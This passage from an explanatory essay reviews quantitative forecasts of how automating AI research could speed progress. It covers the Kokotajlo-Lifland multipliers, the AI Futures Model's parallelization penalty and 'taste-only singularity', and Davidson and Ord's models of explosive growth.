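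They then imagine AI that can also do everything else the best human researcher does, with the laboratory's computing power held fixed:

| Change to the laboratory | Effect on the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Every researcher is 30 times as fast | × 7 |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | × 3 (1.5 to 6) |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | × 2.5 (1.25 to 5) |
| The researchers are less diverse | × 0.28 to 0.95 |
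| All of these together | × 26 (8 to 139) |

A threefold gain from 30 times as many researchers corresponds to an exponent of about 0.32. These are steeply diminishing returns, but they reflect a shortage of computing power for experiments as well as poor coordination. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gain by listing what the extra researchers could do, such as watching experiments and stopping the unpromising ones early.

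If the extra researchers contributed nothing, progress would still be about nine times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median takeoff lasts about a year from the automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. If coordination overhead divided the multipliers for the later stages by three, a rough calculation suggests the takeoff would last two or three years, which is still fast.

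The other guesses matter more. The sevenfold gain from speed starts from the answer of six people who worked on AI safety, who estimated that researchers would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland raised the slowdown to 60% because work at leading laboratories needs more computing power than safety work does. Without that adjustment, the gain would be about 14-fold.

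A second estimate of the total, based on a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, was 24. Its agreement with the first estimate supports it less than an independent estimate would, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers. A third method gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high.

The forecast's greatest uncertainty is how hard the remaining research is. It estimates that people working without AI's help would need 95 years for the last stage, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1 million years. This uncertainty affects the forecast more than any plausible value for the parallelization penalty would.

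### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced. The model includes an explicit penalty for parallel coding. Effective coding labor grows roughly as the square root of the amount of labor, so 100 times as many AI coders provide about ten times as much effective labor.

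This penalty has a limited effect on takeoff because, once AI does all the coding, the shortage of computing power for experiments makes additional coding less and less useful. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, which has no similar penalty. In the model, better AI judgment benefits the whole laboratory, with no loss from copies choosing the same experiments or having to agree on priorities.

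The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. With Lifland's settings from December 2025, this happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would then take 22 months. They would take eight months if each took 30% less time than the last, as in the older AI 2027 forecast.

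When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into a version of the model with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that the skills they didn't measure improve just as quickly, and that gains on a single chip carry over to a laboratory that runs many experiments at once.

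Some recent changes make the model's takeoffs slower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added the time needed to train a model before a laboratory can benefit from new algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters also allowed for serial steps that the model may have missed. In a quarter of that forecaster's simulations, going from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything takes at least six months.

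### A singularity within six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to the wider economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

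As Ord explains, this approach builds on the standard research equation and treats doubling software efficiency as doubling the number of workers. The parameter λ reduces what those workers add, but in this approach they are otherwise available immediately, with no delay while the laboratory reorganizes.

The simplest version of the equation, with one sector and fixed computing power, shows how much λ can affect the date. The time until the singularity is

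1 / (*g* × (λ − β))

where *g* is the initial growth rate and β, as before, is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency at first grows at a rate of tenfold a year, which makes *g* about 2.3. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the singularity comes after 4.3 years. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, it comes after 8.7 years, even though the ratio of λ to β is the same. (These are illustrative values, not the simulation's settings.) If λ is below β, there is no singularity at all unless something else grows too, such as the supply of chips that a richer economy can afford.

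Davidson and colleagues find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and one of those coauthors, point out that there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research. Nobody yet knows, therefore, whether automation will advance fast enough for explosive growth.

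Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real singularity, since something, possibly training time, will stop the process first. If each round of improvement always took three months, there would be 24 rounds in six years and no singularity. But if each round doubled the efficiency of AI software, the software would still end up almost 17 million times as efficient, unless it reached a physical limit first.
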